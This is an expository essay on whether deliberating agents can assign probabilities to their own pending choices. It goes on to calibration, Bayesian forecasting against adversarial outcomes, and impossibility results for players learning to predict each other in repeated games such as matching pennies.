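A woman choosing between tea and coffee is in much the same position as the machine that has to say whether its answer will be "yes". If she decides on tea and nothing stops her, a forecast of tea will turn out right, and the same goes for coffee. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether she can sensibly think, while still making up her mind, that she will probably have tea. The number she would be using is an *option credence*, a probability that a deliberating agent assigns to an act she is now choosing whether to do. ("Credence" is the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.)

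The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a theory of decision should not include option credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to the options she is choosing between. Isaac Levi, an American philosopher, came to agree and gave the view its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view the woman may assign a probability to what her neighbour will drink, and to what she herself will drink next week, but not to the choice in front of her. If Spohn and Levi are right, a predictor that forecasts everyone else well should not forecast its own act while choosing, even when a forecast would do no harm.

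### What the thesis forbids

In 2002 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects the thesis, distinguished two versions of it. On the weak version, a deliberating agent must not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1, and on the strong version she must not give them any probability at all.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends the strong thesis but rewords the weak one, because a probability of 0 doesn't always mean that something is impossible. If a fair coin is tossed forever, for example, an endless run of heads has probability 0 but is still possible. Levi's weak thesis therefore requires only that the agent regard each option as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is much stricter. A woman choosing among tea, coffee and water may be certain that she will have one of the three, but she shouldn't assign any probability to tea, or to "tea or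 coffee".

Levi says that a rational agent should do without option credences, though he does not say they are contradictory. He has two arguments, one about bets and one about usefulness.

### The betting argument

Since Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", many philosophers have defined a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept. If she would pay up to 70 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, her degree of belief in rain is 0.7. The method works for rain because buying the ticket doesn't affect the weather.

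Now suppose that the ticket is about the buyer's own choice. Act A is worth 10 to her and act B is worth 9. Someone offers her, at price P, a ticket that pays S if she does B. She has four options:

| | Without the ticket | With the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Do A | 10 | 10 − P |
| Do B | 9 | 9 + S − P |

Buying the ticket and doing B is the best of the four options if 9 + S − P is more than 10, which means the price P must be below S − 1. If S is 5, she should pay up to 4, and the implied probability of B is 0.8. If S is 50, she should pay up to 49, and the implied probability is 0.98. The implied probability rises with the size of the prize, even though she has learned nothing about herself.

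The numbers don't even behave like probabilities. A ticket that pays 50 if she does A is worth buying at any price below 50, so the same method gives A a probability of 1. Added to the 0.98 for B, that makes 1.98, although the two acts exclude each other and their probabilities can't total more than 1. If the stake S is less than 1, the ticket on B isn't worth buying at any price, so the method gives 0 for B and 1 for A, and these numbers reflect only her preference for A. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) makes the general point that a bet on an act that is up to the bettor adds a reward for doing it.

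Levi's own argument uses a ticket that pays S if the agent does A, the act she prefers to B. She can do A and collect, so she should pay any price up to S, and her betting rate on A is 1. If her betting rate is also her degree of belief, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, she cannot be certain of this and still count B among her options, so A is her only option. The same reasoning applies whenever some options are better than others. Only the best ones remain options, so the rule "choose one of the best options" never eliminates anything. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks a theory of rational choice should sometimes rule out an option, so he gives up option credences.

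Rabinowicz replied that the bets go wrong because offering them changes how likely the act is, and that "the connection between probabilities and betting rates is not as tight" as one might think. The decision theorist Jim Joyce similarly replied in the same year that the argument shows that option credences are hard to measure, not that nobody has them. This seems right. A warm thermometer gives a false reading for a drop of cold water, but the drop had a temperature before the thermometer touched it. Only someone who defines credence by betting, as Ramsey did, can conclude that a credence does not exist because no bet measures it.

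Rabinowicz also objects that a man who doubts whether he will do A may be wary of paying for a ticket on A, even if he is ready to buy the ticket and do A together. Levi answers that the doubt doesn't belong in the case. If the man controls both the purchase and the act, then choosing "buy and do A" brings about both. If he controls only the purchase, he can have a probability for A because he isn't deliberating about A. Levi's answer is fair, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem, since he himself says that a deliberating agent's betting rate doesn't reveal how probable she thinks the act is.

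Levi has more trouble with a case in which A and B are equally good. Rabinowicz objects that, by Levi's reasoning, the agent would have to be certain of both A and B. Levi replies that no rational agent would pay S for each of two tickets when only one can pay out. That is true if she must buy them as a pair. But if a seller offers just one ticket, on either act, she should pay any price below S, because she loses nothing by doing the act she bet on.

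Levi's argument also depends on inferring "B is not an option for her" from "she is certain she will do A", a step that doesn't involve bets. A woman who knows that she takes the larger of two sums when she sees them can be certain that she will take 10 and not 9. She could still take the 9, and would if she chose to. The rule "take the larger sum" also still guides her choice, since her certainty comes from knowing that she will follow it.

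### The argument that option credences are useless

Spohn argues, as does Levi, that a decision theory should include a probability only if it helps to work out what the options are worth, and that an agent's probabilities for her own options don't help. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3. Going out without an umbrella is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and carrying one is worth 6 in any weather. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, so she should leave it. This calculation uses the chance of rain but not the chance that she will leave the umbrella. If it used that too, she could reason that she ought to leave the umbrella because she is likely to. Joyce, who opposes Levi, agrees that this kind of reasoning is always a fallacy.

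The dispute matters outside philosophy because some well-known theories use option credences. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory gives a probability to every proposition, including "I do A". Levi thinks the quarrel between evidential and causal decision theory arises only in problems that rely on option credences. In game theory, Robert Aumann argued in 1987 that rational players will reach a "correlated equilibrium", in which no player gains by departing from what a shared signal recommends to her. He assumed that the players start from the same set of probabilities, which covers each player's own acts as well as everyone else's. Levi concludes that such a set of probabilities cannot exist. Someone who finds these theories valuable could equally take them as evidence that option credences are useful.

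Joyce accepts that option credences play no part in judging which act is best, but he uses them to help explain how a decision comes about. In his model, an agent's confidence that she will decide on A rises and falls as she learns more about how good A is. If A and B look equally good, she is equally confident of each. When she becomes certain that she will decide on A, she has decided on A. For example, she might start at 0.5 for tea, move to 0.7 when she remembers the coffee is old, and reach 1 when she finds there is no milk.

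These beliefs change without the kind of evidence that other beliefs need, and Joyce suspects that this is why they trouble people. He answers with the philosopher David Velleman's idea that a belief about one's own decision can be self-fulfilling. An agent who knows that her belief is self-fulfilling may adopt it whatever her other evidence suggests, because adopting it will supply the evidence. If her chance of choosing tea always equals her confidence that she will, the response map is f(p) = p, and her preferences can determine her confidence without any loss of accuracy.

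Liu and Price consider another possible reason for wanting option credences, though they don't say that Joyce relies on it. An agent who controls her act thinks "if I decide on A, I will do A". If conditional probability is defined as a ratio of two unconditional probabilities, she also needs a probability for deciding on A. Liu and Price answer that many writers, including Ramsey, have treated conditional probability as basic. A person can be sure that a bell will ring if she presses a button without having any view about whether she will press it.

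The 0.7 in the tea example measures how far the woman has got in making up her mind, which is different from a forecast of what she will do. A friend who knows that there is no milk and that she hates black coffee may already assign a probability of 0.99. For this reason, Liu and Price think Joyce has relabelled what Ramsey would call a half-formed intention. A belief is at fault if it fails to match the world, whereas a mismatch between an intention and the world means that the agent hasn't done what she intended. Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs share features of both, and Liu and Price regard the choice of label as largely a matter of terminology.

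They attach more weight to a principle that Joyce and his opponents both accept, which Joyce called the *evidential autonomy thesis* in 2007. It holds that a rational agent, while deliberating, may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. It covers only the act she is deliberating about, and only if that act depends entirely on her decision. She may still consider the evidence if she wants to.

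### Gaps in belief

Alan Hájek argued against the strong thesis in 2016 and renamed it "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences", or DARC. His objections, quoted at length in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), mostly concern the gaps that the thesis leaves in a person's beliefs. Suppose that this morning you think it 50 per cent likely that you will choose red wine tonight. According to the thesis, you stop having any probability for that choice when you start to deliberate, and you have one again once you have decided. Neither change is a response to evidence in the way that standard probability theory requires.

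If an agent can have no probability for a pending choice, some propositions that depend on that choice also lack one. In Hájek's example, he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no probability for going to Iraq, he can have none for "my wife will be worried".

Liu and Price reply that gaps like these are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but at lunch she learned something relevant and is still working out what it means. A constable who reported that she "is" 75 per cent confident would mislead his superiors, and he has no other number to report. Similarly, an airport arrivals board shows no arrival time while its flaps are turning. Deliberation also takes time, so it is no surprise if some beliefs are suspended while it lasts.

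The comparison weakens Hájek's complaint but doesn't remove it. If the police need to know at three o'clock whether to put a guard on the cook, Miss Marple has to act on some view of the butler, even if she hasn't finished reasoning. Liu and Price also grant that a faster thinker would have shorter gaps, so the comparison gives no principled reason why a deliberating agent must have gaps at all.

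Hájek's best objection, for the purposes of self-prediction, is about identity. You form a probability for what some agent will choose, based on a full account of her options and habits, and then discover that the agent is you. It would be odd if this discovery left you without a probability. If anything, you should predict better than other observers, because you have all their evidence and can also look into your own mind.

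Liu and Price answer this with *transparency*, an idea they take from the philosopher Richard Moran. I answer a question about what I believe now by considering what the belief is about. If someone asks me whether I believe that it is raining, I look out of the window, whereas I would search my memory for evidence about myself if they asked whether I believed yesterday that it would rain. Moran holds that choice works in the same way. When I ask myself what I am going to do now, I consider what I have reason to do, and my answer is a decision.

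In Liu and Price's example, a guest at a bed-and-breakfast keeps saying that he expects to order toast the next day, and then doesn't order it. The owner finally asks him whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. The second question sounds absurd, and Liu and Price think this is because it only repeats the first for someone who is deciding at that moment. So an agent does have a special way of knowing what she will do, as Hájek says, but she knows it by deciding, and while she is deciding, this takes the place of the ordinary study of evidence about herself.

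But the woman who finds that the file describes her can still read it and work out what a stranger ought to conclude from it. Liu and Price describe a similar case, in which a phone predicts its owner's choices from his restaurant bookings and purchases. It can go on predicting whether he will order toast while he is deciding. They reply that the phone is not part of the agent, because it bears no responsibility for what he decides. They don't object to using "agent" for the man and the phone together, but the thesis is then false of that agent.

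They also imagine two machines that choose at random between left and right. One tosses a coin inside itself and can study the coin during the toss, so it can give left a probability of 50 per cent before the coin lands. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that, and can't consider any evidence until the processor is back in place. Whether a machine has a gap in its forecasts of itself therefore depends on how its engineers built it. People may be more like the second machine if choosing takes up all their attention, but that wouldn't show that every agent has the same gap.

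Much of the dispute about whether people can assign probabilities to their own pending choices is verbal, in the way Liu and Price suggest. Levi, Joyce and Ramsey can agree on everything that goes on in someone's head during a decision and still disagree about which part of it to call a credence. However they use the word, it remains an open question whether someone whose phone tells him he is 95 per cent likely to choose toast can believe the prediction and still go on deciding.

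### Whether I will, and whether to

In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), Pamela Hieronymi argues that a person can predict their own pending choice. She is arguing against philosophers who follow Kant in assigning prediction and decision to two "standpoints" that a person can't occupy at once. She thinks prediction and decision differ in the questions they answer. If you predict that you will lose a tennis match, you have answered *whether you will* lose, and your reasons are evidence, such as your opponent's serve. If you decide to throw the match, you have answered *whether to* lose, and your reasons are whatever you think makes losing worthwhile. You can ask the first kind of question about anyone, but the second only about yourself.

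Predicting your own action, however confidently, does not amount to deciding on it. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who have put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will make you go for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but to walk intentionally you still have to decide to walk, for reasons that seem to you to count in favour of walking.

Many philosophers have inferred from this that someone who is certain what she will do can't still be deciding whether to do it. Hieronymi thinks they confuse certainty with what she calls imperviousness, meaning that your decisions can't affect the outcome. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30 per cent chance of a fatal illness and no way to change it, so she has nothing to decide even though the outcome is uncertain. Someone else may be certain that she will marry her partner because she is certain how she will decide. The marriage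 still depends on her decision, so it would be a mistake for her to sit back and wait for it to happen.

An opponent can object that the agent is certain only because she has, in effect, already decided. Hieronymi answers with a case where the confidence comes from someone else. Your closest friend tells you that you will adopt a certain child. You trust your friend's judgement of you and believe the prediction. But the decision is complicated, and you haven't made it because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you think it over, the reasons for adopting gradually become clear. You can deliberate in this way without forgetting the prediction or putting it aside. If anything, Hieronymi says, you become more confident that your friend knows you well.

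The example counts against both the strong thesis and Levi's weak one, since you may be certain that you will adopt while you are still deciding whether to. Supporters of the thesis can rightly say that you don't use the forecast when you weigh the reasons for adopting. But you still have the forecast and could use it for something else, such as pricing a larger flat.

In this example, hearing the forecast either leaves your decision unchanged or makes you a little readier to adopt, so the forecast stays correct. Hieronymi doesn't discuss this feature. If you resented being predictable, the friend's confidence might put you off, and you couldn't go on believing a forecast that you could see was driving you the other way. Belief in a forecast can last through a decision if the response map has a fixed point near that forecast, as it does here. The response map of Scriven's contrarian has no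 fixed point.

Other forecasts of one's own behaviour are unwelcome. Professor Procrastinate, a standard example in ethics, is invited to review a book and has good reason to do it, but he predicts that he will put it off and never write the review. Suppose, using invented figures, that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting but not writing it is worth 0. If he thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of writing it, accepting is worth only 2, and he should decline. He should accept only if the chance is above 60 per cent.

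Here a probability for his own act is useful to Procrastinate. This doesn't contradict Levi, because the act Procrastinate predicts comes later than the one he is choosing. Levi allows predictions of later choices, and so did Ramsey, who said that a person can ask "Shall I be able to keep it up?" only by "dissociating one's future self". Levi even concludes from the thesis that choosing a whole plan in advance isn't equivalent to choosing step by step. Procrastinate's case shows why, since "accept and write" is the best plan on the list but today he can choose only the first half.

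In Hieronymi's view, Procrastinate does nothing wrong by predicting himself. His problem is that he can't rely on his later self to do what he now thinks best. He could try to change the prediction, for instance with a side bet that makes failure expensive. If he can't change it, declining is more responsible than accepting with fresh resolve.

Hieronymi thinks that a forecast can enter into a decision improperly. She takes an example from the philosopher Stephen White, about a man called Pierre who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now to impress some popular people. In another version, he tells it now because he would otherwise let it slip when it would do the friend more harm. Pierre makes the same forecast in both versions but behaves badly only in the first. According to Hieronymi, this is because in the first version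 he acts on the kind of reason that he himself would regard as a poor reason for telling the secret later.

### Prediction and planning in one machine

In December 2025 a related question came up on an internet forum, about how minds and machines work rather than what is rational. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He finds the place in his mind that holds his next movement, puts in an image of himself getting up, and lets it happen. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan. He isn't trying to assign getting up a higher probability than his past mornings justify.

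Yudkowsky explains the feeling by supposing that the human brain controls movement with some machinery that evolved for prediction. Active inference is a theory in neuroscience on which perception and action are both ways of reducing prediction error. Yudkowsky rejects the conclusion its supporters draw from this sort of reuse. He thinks prediction and planning are different kinds of work that happen to share parts in the brain. His evidence is the chess computer Deep Blue, which kept the two separate and beat the world champion in 1997.

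Chess programs of this type have to assume something about their own later moves. If the program's possible moves in some later position score 3, 5 and 2, it values the position at 5, because it assumes that it will play the best move. How often it has played each move in the past doesn't affect this value. This supports Yudkowsky, since the program plans without any option credences. But "I will play the move that scores 5" is still a forecast, and it can be wrong, because the program will search further ahead when it reaches the position and may then find that another move scores higher.

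In the comments, one reader agreed with Yudkowsky about small problems but disagreed about large ones, giving the example of writing a blog post. Nobody can compare all possible posts, so a writer decides about parts, such as whether to write for readers like Alice or readers like Bob, and whether to include a certain idea. The writer needs to predict whether the idea will go in to choose the audience, and needs to predict the audience to decide about the idea. The writer therefore plans each choice while working on it and predicts it while working on the other. The reader suspected that any sufficiently capable planner would have such loops, not only one with a badly organised brain.

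The loop can lead a planner to a worse choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a post for Alice is worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it, and a post for Bob is worth 4 with the idea and 7 without it. A planner that compares all four combinations will pick the one worth 10. Suppose instead that one part of the planner chooses the audience, another decides whether to include the idea, and each predicts the other's choice. If they start with a 0.2 probability that the post is for Alice and a 0.2 probability that it includes the idea, Bob has a higher expected value than Alice (6.4 to 3.6), and leaving the idea out has a higher expected value than including it (6 to 5.2). The planner writes the post worth 7, and both forecasts turn out to be more accurate than an even guess. If both probabilities start at 0.6, the planner writes the post worth 10. Comparing every combination avoids the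 problem, but thirty yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion combinations.

The reader is therefore right that a large planner will probably have to forecast some of its own decisions, but that doesn't make planning a kind of prediction. In the example, the part that chooses the audience uses a forecast about the idea, never one about its own choice. If it took "I will probably write for Bob" as a reason to write for Bob, it would commit the fallacy that Joyce and Levi both condemn.

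### Pointing the model at its own choice

The strong thesis fails as a rule for all agents. A bet can't measure an option credence, and an agent doesn't need one to compare her options, but she can still have one. Hieronymi's example of the friend shows how a person might get a forecast of her own pending decision, and a machine with a separate forecasting part could produce one whenever its engineers wanted. A narrower rule holds, which is that while an agent is choosing, the probability that she will do something is no reason for her to do it. The exception is when the forecast itself has consequences, for example if somebody pays her for being predictable.

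Suppose the model that has learned to forecast which of two numbers other agents will pick must now pick one itself, and that 1 is worth 10 to it while 0 is worth 9. It has picked 1 in 70 per cent of similar cases, and from that record it forecasts a probability of 0.7 that it will pick 1. This is a reasonable estimate for an observer who doesn't know what the options are worth, but the model is about to compare them. If it reliably takes the larger amount, its forecast should rise to nearly 1 once it has made the comparison. To forecast its own choice accurately, the model has to take account of its own deliberation, which a method for predicting other agents from their records leaves out.

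A model that used its forecast in place of the comparison would pick 1 with probability 0.7 because that was the forecast. It would earn 9.7 on average, when it could have earned 10 every time. Its forecasts would also be perfectly calibrated, so checking their accuracy would never reveal the mistake.

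## Learning to predict other learners (1982–2005)

The 0.7 in this example came from a record of past picks. Grunberg and Modigliani, and later Scriven, assumed the predictor already knew how its target would respond, and asked whether a correct forecast existed. From the early 1980s, statisticians and game theorists asked whether a predictor that starts without this knowledge can learn it from experience. It can if the truth is among the possibilities it has allowed for. That condition is easy to meet when the target is a biased coin, but much harder when the target is an opponent who is also learning.

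### What a Bayesian learner can count on

The standard model of such a predictor is a *Bayesian mixture*. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability for the next event after any history. Each hypothesis has a positive weight, called its prior probability, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each event, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that event, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 again.

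Suppose a predictor gives weight 0.01 to the hypothesis that an agent picks 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and 0.99 to the hypothesis that it tosses a fair coin. The first ten picks fit the alternating pattern. These picks had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/1,024 under the second, so the weight on alternation rises to 0.91. The predictor now assigns a probability of about 96 per cent to the next pick being 0.

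If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the mixture gives every sequence of events at least w times its true probability, which limits how wrong its forecasts can be. For yes-or-no events, the squared differences between the forecasts and the true probabilities add up, on average, to at most ½ ln(1/w), however long the sequence. If w is one in a million, this limit is about 6.9, so the forecasts miss by 0.1 or more at most about 690 times on average. If w is 0, it stays at 0 because updating only multiplies it, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

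### Calibration, and the weather that defeats it

Statisticians also wanted a test that doesn't refer to true probabilities, since nobody observes those. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30 per cent of the days to which he gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. This is a modest requirement. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), rainy and sunny days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 100 per cent chance of rain on each rainy day and 0 per cent on each sunny day is calibrated, but so is one who gives 50 per cent every day.

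Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated. The theorem applies to any forecaster who updates on each day's weather before forecasting the next day's. It holds for any set of test days, as long as the choice of each day doesn't depend on that day's weather. On each test day, given all he knows, the forecaster's expected value for the outcome minus the forecast is zero. He is therefore certain that the average difference will approach zero as the number of test days grows.

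Dawid found this disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day and gives tomorrow's maximum an even chance of exceeding it, but for years the maximum exceeds it on 80 per cent of days. Anyone else would advise him to name a higher temperature. But his probabilities already take the whole record into account, and they still give even odds for tomorrow. If he corrects the figure, he abandons his own probabilities. He could avoid the conflict only with a prior that was calibrated whatever the weather turned out to be, and Dawid thought the existence of one "doubtful, although not impossible".

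Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed in one page that no prior can be self-calibrating. He let the probability of rain depend on the forecast through a response map with no fixed point, so no forecast equals the probability of rain that results from it. If the forecast p is at most one half, the probability of rain is p + ½, and otherwise it is 1 − p. It rains on about 80 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3 and about 30 per cent of those with a forecast of 0.7.

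In a simpler, deterministic version, it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half, so the weather behaves like the wired-up machine. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) credits the result to Oakes and to a comment by Dawid published alongside Oakes's paper. The table shows the forecasts of a Bayesian who thinks that each day has the same unknown chance of rain and starts with all values of that chance equally likely. After r rainy days out of n, his forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

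| Day | Rainy days so far | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.50 | dry |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.33 | rain |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | dry |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.40 | rain |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | dry |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.43 | rain |
| 7 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | dry |
| 8 | 3 of 7 | 0.44 | rain |
| 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | dry |
| 10 | 4 of 9 | 0.45 | rain |

It never rained on the five days with a forecast of 0.5, and it always rained on the five days with a lower forecast. No other forecaster would do better, because any forecast below one half is too low by more than one half, and any forecast of one half or above is too high by at least one half. These errors can't cancel within either group of days.

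The table also shows that this forecaster fails only if the test separates forecasts of exactly 0.5 from those just below. His forecasts settle near 0.5 and it rains on half the days, so he will eventually pass a test that groups together all forecasts between 0.45 and 0.55. A cleverer forecaster would notice the alternation and forecast 0 for day 11, but then it would rain.

Adding this weather to the list of hypotheses doesn't help a Bayesian either. The weather depends on the mixture's own forecasts, so adding a hypothesis changes the forecasts and therefore the weather that defeats them. The weather that defeats the final mixture can't have positive weight in that mixture. If it did, the forecasts would have to approach the true probabilities, but they always miss by at least one half.

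Belot argues that weather of this kind is "typical" in the topologist's sense. To show this, he imagines two players who take turns adding a block of days to an endless weather record. One wants a given forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other wants him to fail. The second player always wins, because on each turn she can contradict the forecasts until the forecaster's average error is large again. Such records can still be improbable, though. If a fair coin decides the weather, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated with probability 1. Belot's result counts against a Bayesian's certainty that he will be calibrated, but it doesn't show that he will usually fail in practice.

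### What a coin toss can repair

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treated forecasting as a game against "nature", their name for whatever produces the outcomes. Oakes had shown that a forecaster who can't randomise loses this game. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who can randomise can stay as close to calibration as he likes, whatever the outcomes.

One simple method of this kind uses a fixed list of forecasts, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. For each forecast, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of rainy days minus the number the forecast implied. Suppose the tally is +3 for 0.4, which has been too low, and −3 for 0.5, which has been too high. He tosses a coin to choose between them. If it rains, either the first tally worsens to +3.6 or the second improves to −2.5. If it stays dry, either the first improves to +2.6 or the second worsens to −3.5.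 Ignoring signs, the total error grows by 0.05 on average whether it rains or not, so choosing the weather to thwart the forecaster would not make it grow faster.

The tally for a forecast of 0 can't be negative and the tally for 1 can't be positive. So there is always either a neighbouring pair like this one or a forecast whose tally is zero, which he can announce. When the two tallies differ in size, he chooses the forecast with the smaller error more often, in proportion. He can make the average error per day as small as he wants by using a finer list.

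Randomising works only if the day's weather does not depend on that day's coin toss. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method, the odds and every earlier toss. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual assumption as an adversary that sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation. If the weather depends on the number he announces, the coin is useless. For example, if 0.4 brings rain and 0.5 brings a dry day, both tallies get worse. The wired-up machine has the same problem because it reads its stated forecast before it picks. Randomising would help only if the machine had to pick before the number was drawn.

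Some forecasting methods can also do without the coin if the test is less sharp. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, describe such a test, called continuous calibration, which lets a forecast near the boundary between two groups count partly towards each. In the ten-day table, forecasts of 0.45 and 0.5 would then fall largely into the same groups, where the rainy and dry days average out. They also show that if someone always takes the action that is best according to a calibrated forecast, then in the long run she could not have done better by always taking some other action on the days with that forecast. But she may still miss a pattern, such as alternation, from which she could have learned much more.

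### Players who learn about each other

In game theory, the agent being predicted has its own aims. Suppose two people play the same game repeatedly, and each sees everything the other has done. A *policy* is a rule that gives a player's action, or the probabilities of her actions, after every history of play. Each player has a prior over the other's possible policies, updates it after every round, and then does whatever has the highest expected payoff, valuing later payoffs less than earlier ones.

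Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict each other if each one's prior gives positive weight to the policy the other is using. They called this condition a *grain of truth*. From some round on, play is also close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching policies. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the players don't have to know each other's payoffs or assume that the other player is rational.

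The learning half of the theorem applies the same Bayesian guarantee to an opponent instead of the weather, and it needs the grain of truth for the same reason. But unlike the weather, the opponent chooses her policy as a best response to her own beliefs. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a reasonably large set of policies that contains the best responses of players who expect their opponents to use policies from that set.

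Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the policies in the set cooperate until a chosen round or until either player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. The set also includes a policy that defects for ever only once the other player has defected. A player who is nearly sure that her opponent will first defect in round 20 may do best to defect in round 19. The policy that first defects in round 19 is also in the set, so a player who expects policies of this kind will respond with another of them. Wyeth and colleagues note that the set works only for this one game, which the players must know they are playing.

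### Matching pennies

Two players each show heads or tails. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. As with Holmes and Moriarty, the only equilibrium is for both to toss a fair coin.

Suppose that each player starts by believing that the other shows heads with some fixed unknown probability, and estimates it as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after seeing r heads in n rounds. Suppose also that both show heads when they are indifferent. In the first ten rounds, A shows three heads and then seven tails, while B shows one head, five tails and then four heads. Before round 7, for instance, A has seen one head in six rounds, gives B a 25 per cent chance of heads, and shows tails. B has seen three heads in six, is indifferent, and shows heads. Each player's next action is certain in every round, yet the probability the other assigns to heads is always at least 25 percentage points from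 the correct value of 0 or 100 per cent.

The players go wrong because each assumes that the other plays like a biased coin. But a player who assumes this shows heads for sure or tails for sure, depending on the history, unless her forecast makes her exactly indifferent. A's best response to her model of B is therefore a policy that B's model of A leaves out, and vice versa.

Foster and Young (2001) point out in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that, under this learning rule, the long-run frequency of heads approaches one half for both players. An outside observer who wanted only those frequencies could therefore forecast them well, even though the players would keep failing to forecast each other.

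Let p be the probability everyone assigns to A showing heads. If p is above one half, B should show tails, and A, who can work this out, should show tails too. If p is below one half, both should show heads. A's response map is therefore the same as the strict contrarian's, except at p = ½, where both players are indifferent and may toss coins. A falsifies forecasts of her play only because her opponent uses them.

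Adding hypotheses can help one player, but it doesn't solve the problem if both players do it. If A added the hypothesis that B counts frequencies and responds to them, she would soon recognise B's policy and win every round. But if B added the same hypothesis about A, neither would still be a frequency-counter, and each would again use a policy that the other had left out. Including all policies would cover every best response, but there are too many for a prior to give each one positive weight.

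### Two impossibility results

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that this difficulty extends beyond biased coins. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse enough and each player optimises, then each will choose a policy that the other was certain she would not use. He generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003; final version 2005).

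The result applies to games like matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others, and where a player can't safely commit to a definite action. (A player who does so can be held to no wins at all, whereas she can win at least half the rounds if she knows her opponent's probabilities.) Wyeth and colleagues list four conditions that no set of policies can satisfy together in such a game:

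- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's actions if both use policies from the set.
- Caution and symmetry: if a policy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same policy with heads and tails exchanged.
- Purity: for every policy in the set that randomises, the set also contains one that doesn't, and that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
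- Consistency: each player has a best response, or nearly a best response, in the set.

In matching pennies, the argument is roughly as follows. Suppose that A has a nearly best response in the set. By purity, the set also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the first policy might have taken. By caution and symmetry, it contains a policy for B that works out what A's deterministic policy will do and shows the other side of the coin. Learnability requires A to learn to predict this policy of B's. But A's deterministic policy loses to it in every round, so she could do far better once she can predict B. Neither the deterministic policy nor the original policy it came from is therefore close to a best response. This is a diagonal argument, in which B's policy plays the role of the agent that consults a forecast and reverses it.

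Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that Nachbar's conditions are too strong, because players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every policy in the set. With this weaker requirement, he finds that learning is consistent in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. For example, when two drivers must settle on a side of the road, a driver who expects the other to keep left will keep left herself, as the other expects. In matching pennies, by contrast, one player always gains by doing what the other doesn't expect.

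Foster and Young dropped the assumption that players are Bayesian and allowed any learning rule based on observed actions. In their example, the winner of each round of matching pennies gets a prize that depends on which sides the coins show. B gets a coke if she wins with tails and a bag of chips if she wins with heads, and A doesn't know how much B likes either. If either player is sure to show a particular side, a good predictor will expect it, and one of the two will want to change. So for both to predict well, at least one must be randomising. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if her options are worth exactly the same to her.

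Suppose a coke is worth 1.02 to B and chips are worth 0.99, and ignore what she pays when she loses. If she expects heads from A with probability p, showing tails is worth 1.02p to her and showing heads is worth 0.99(1 − p). The two are equal only if p is exactly 33/67, or about 0.4925. At 0.4926 she shows tails for sure. Foster and Young add small random amounts from a continuous range to the payoffs once, before play begins. B's forecast in any round can take only finitely many values, because only finitely many histories are possible by then, so the probability that one of these values makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

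This covers players who care only about the current round. The harder part of the proof extends the result to players who look ahead, in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses all the actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Learning to predict here means that the average squared error of a player's forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed.

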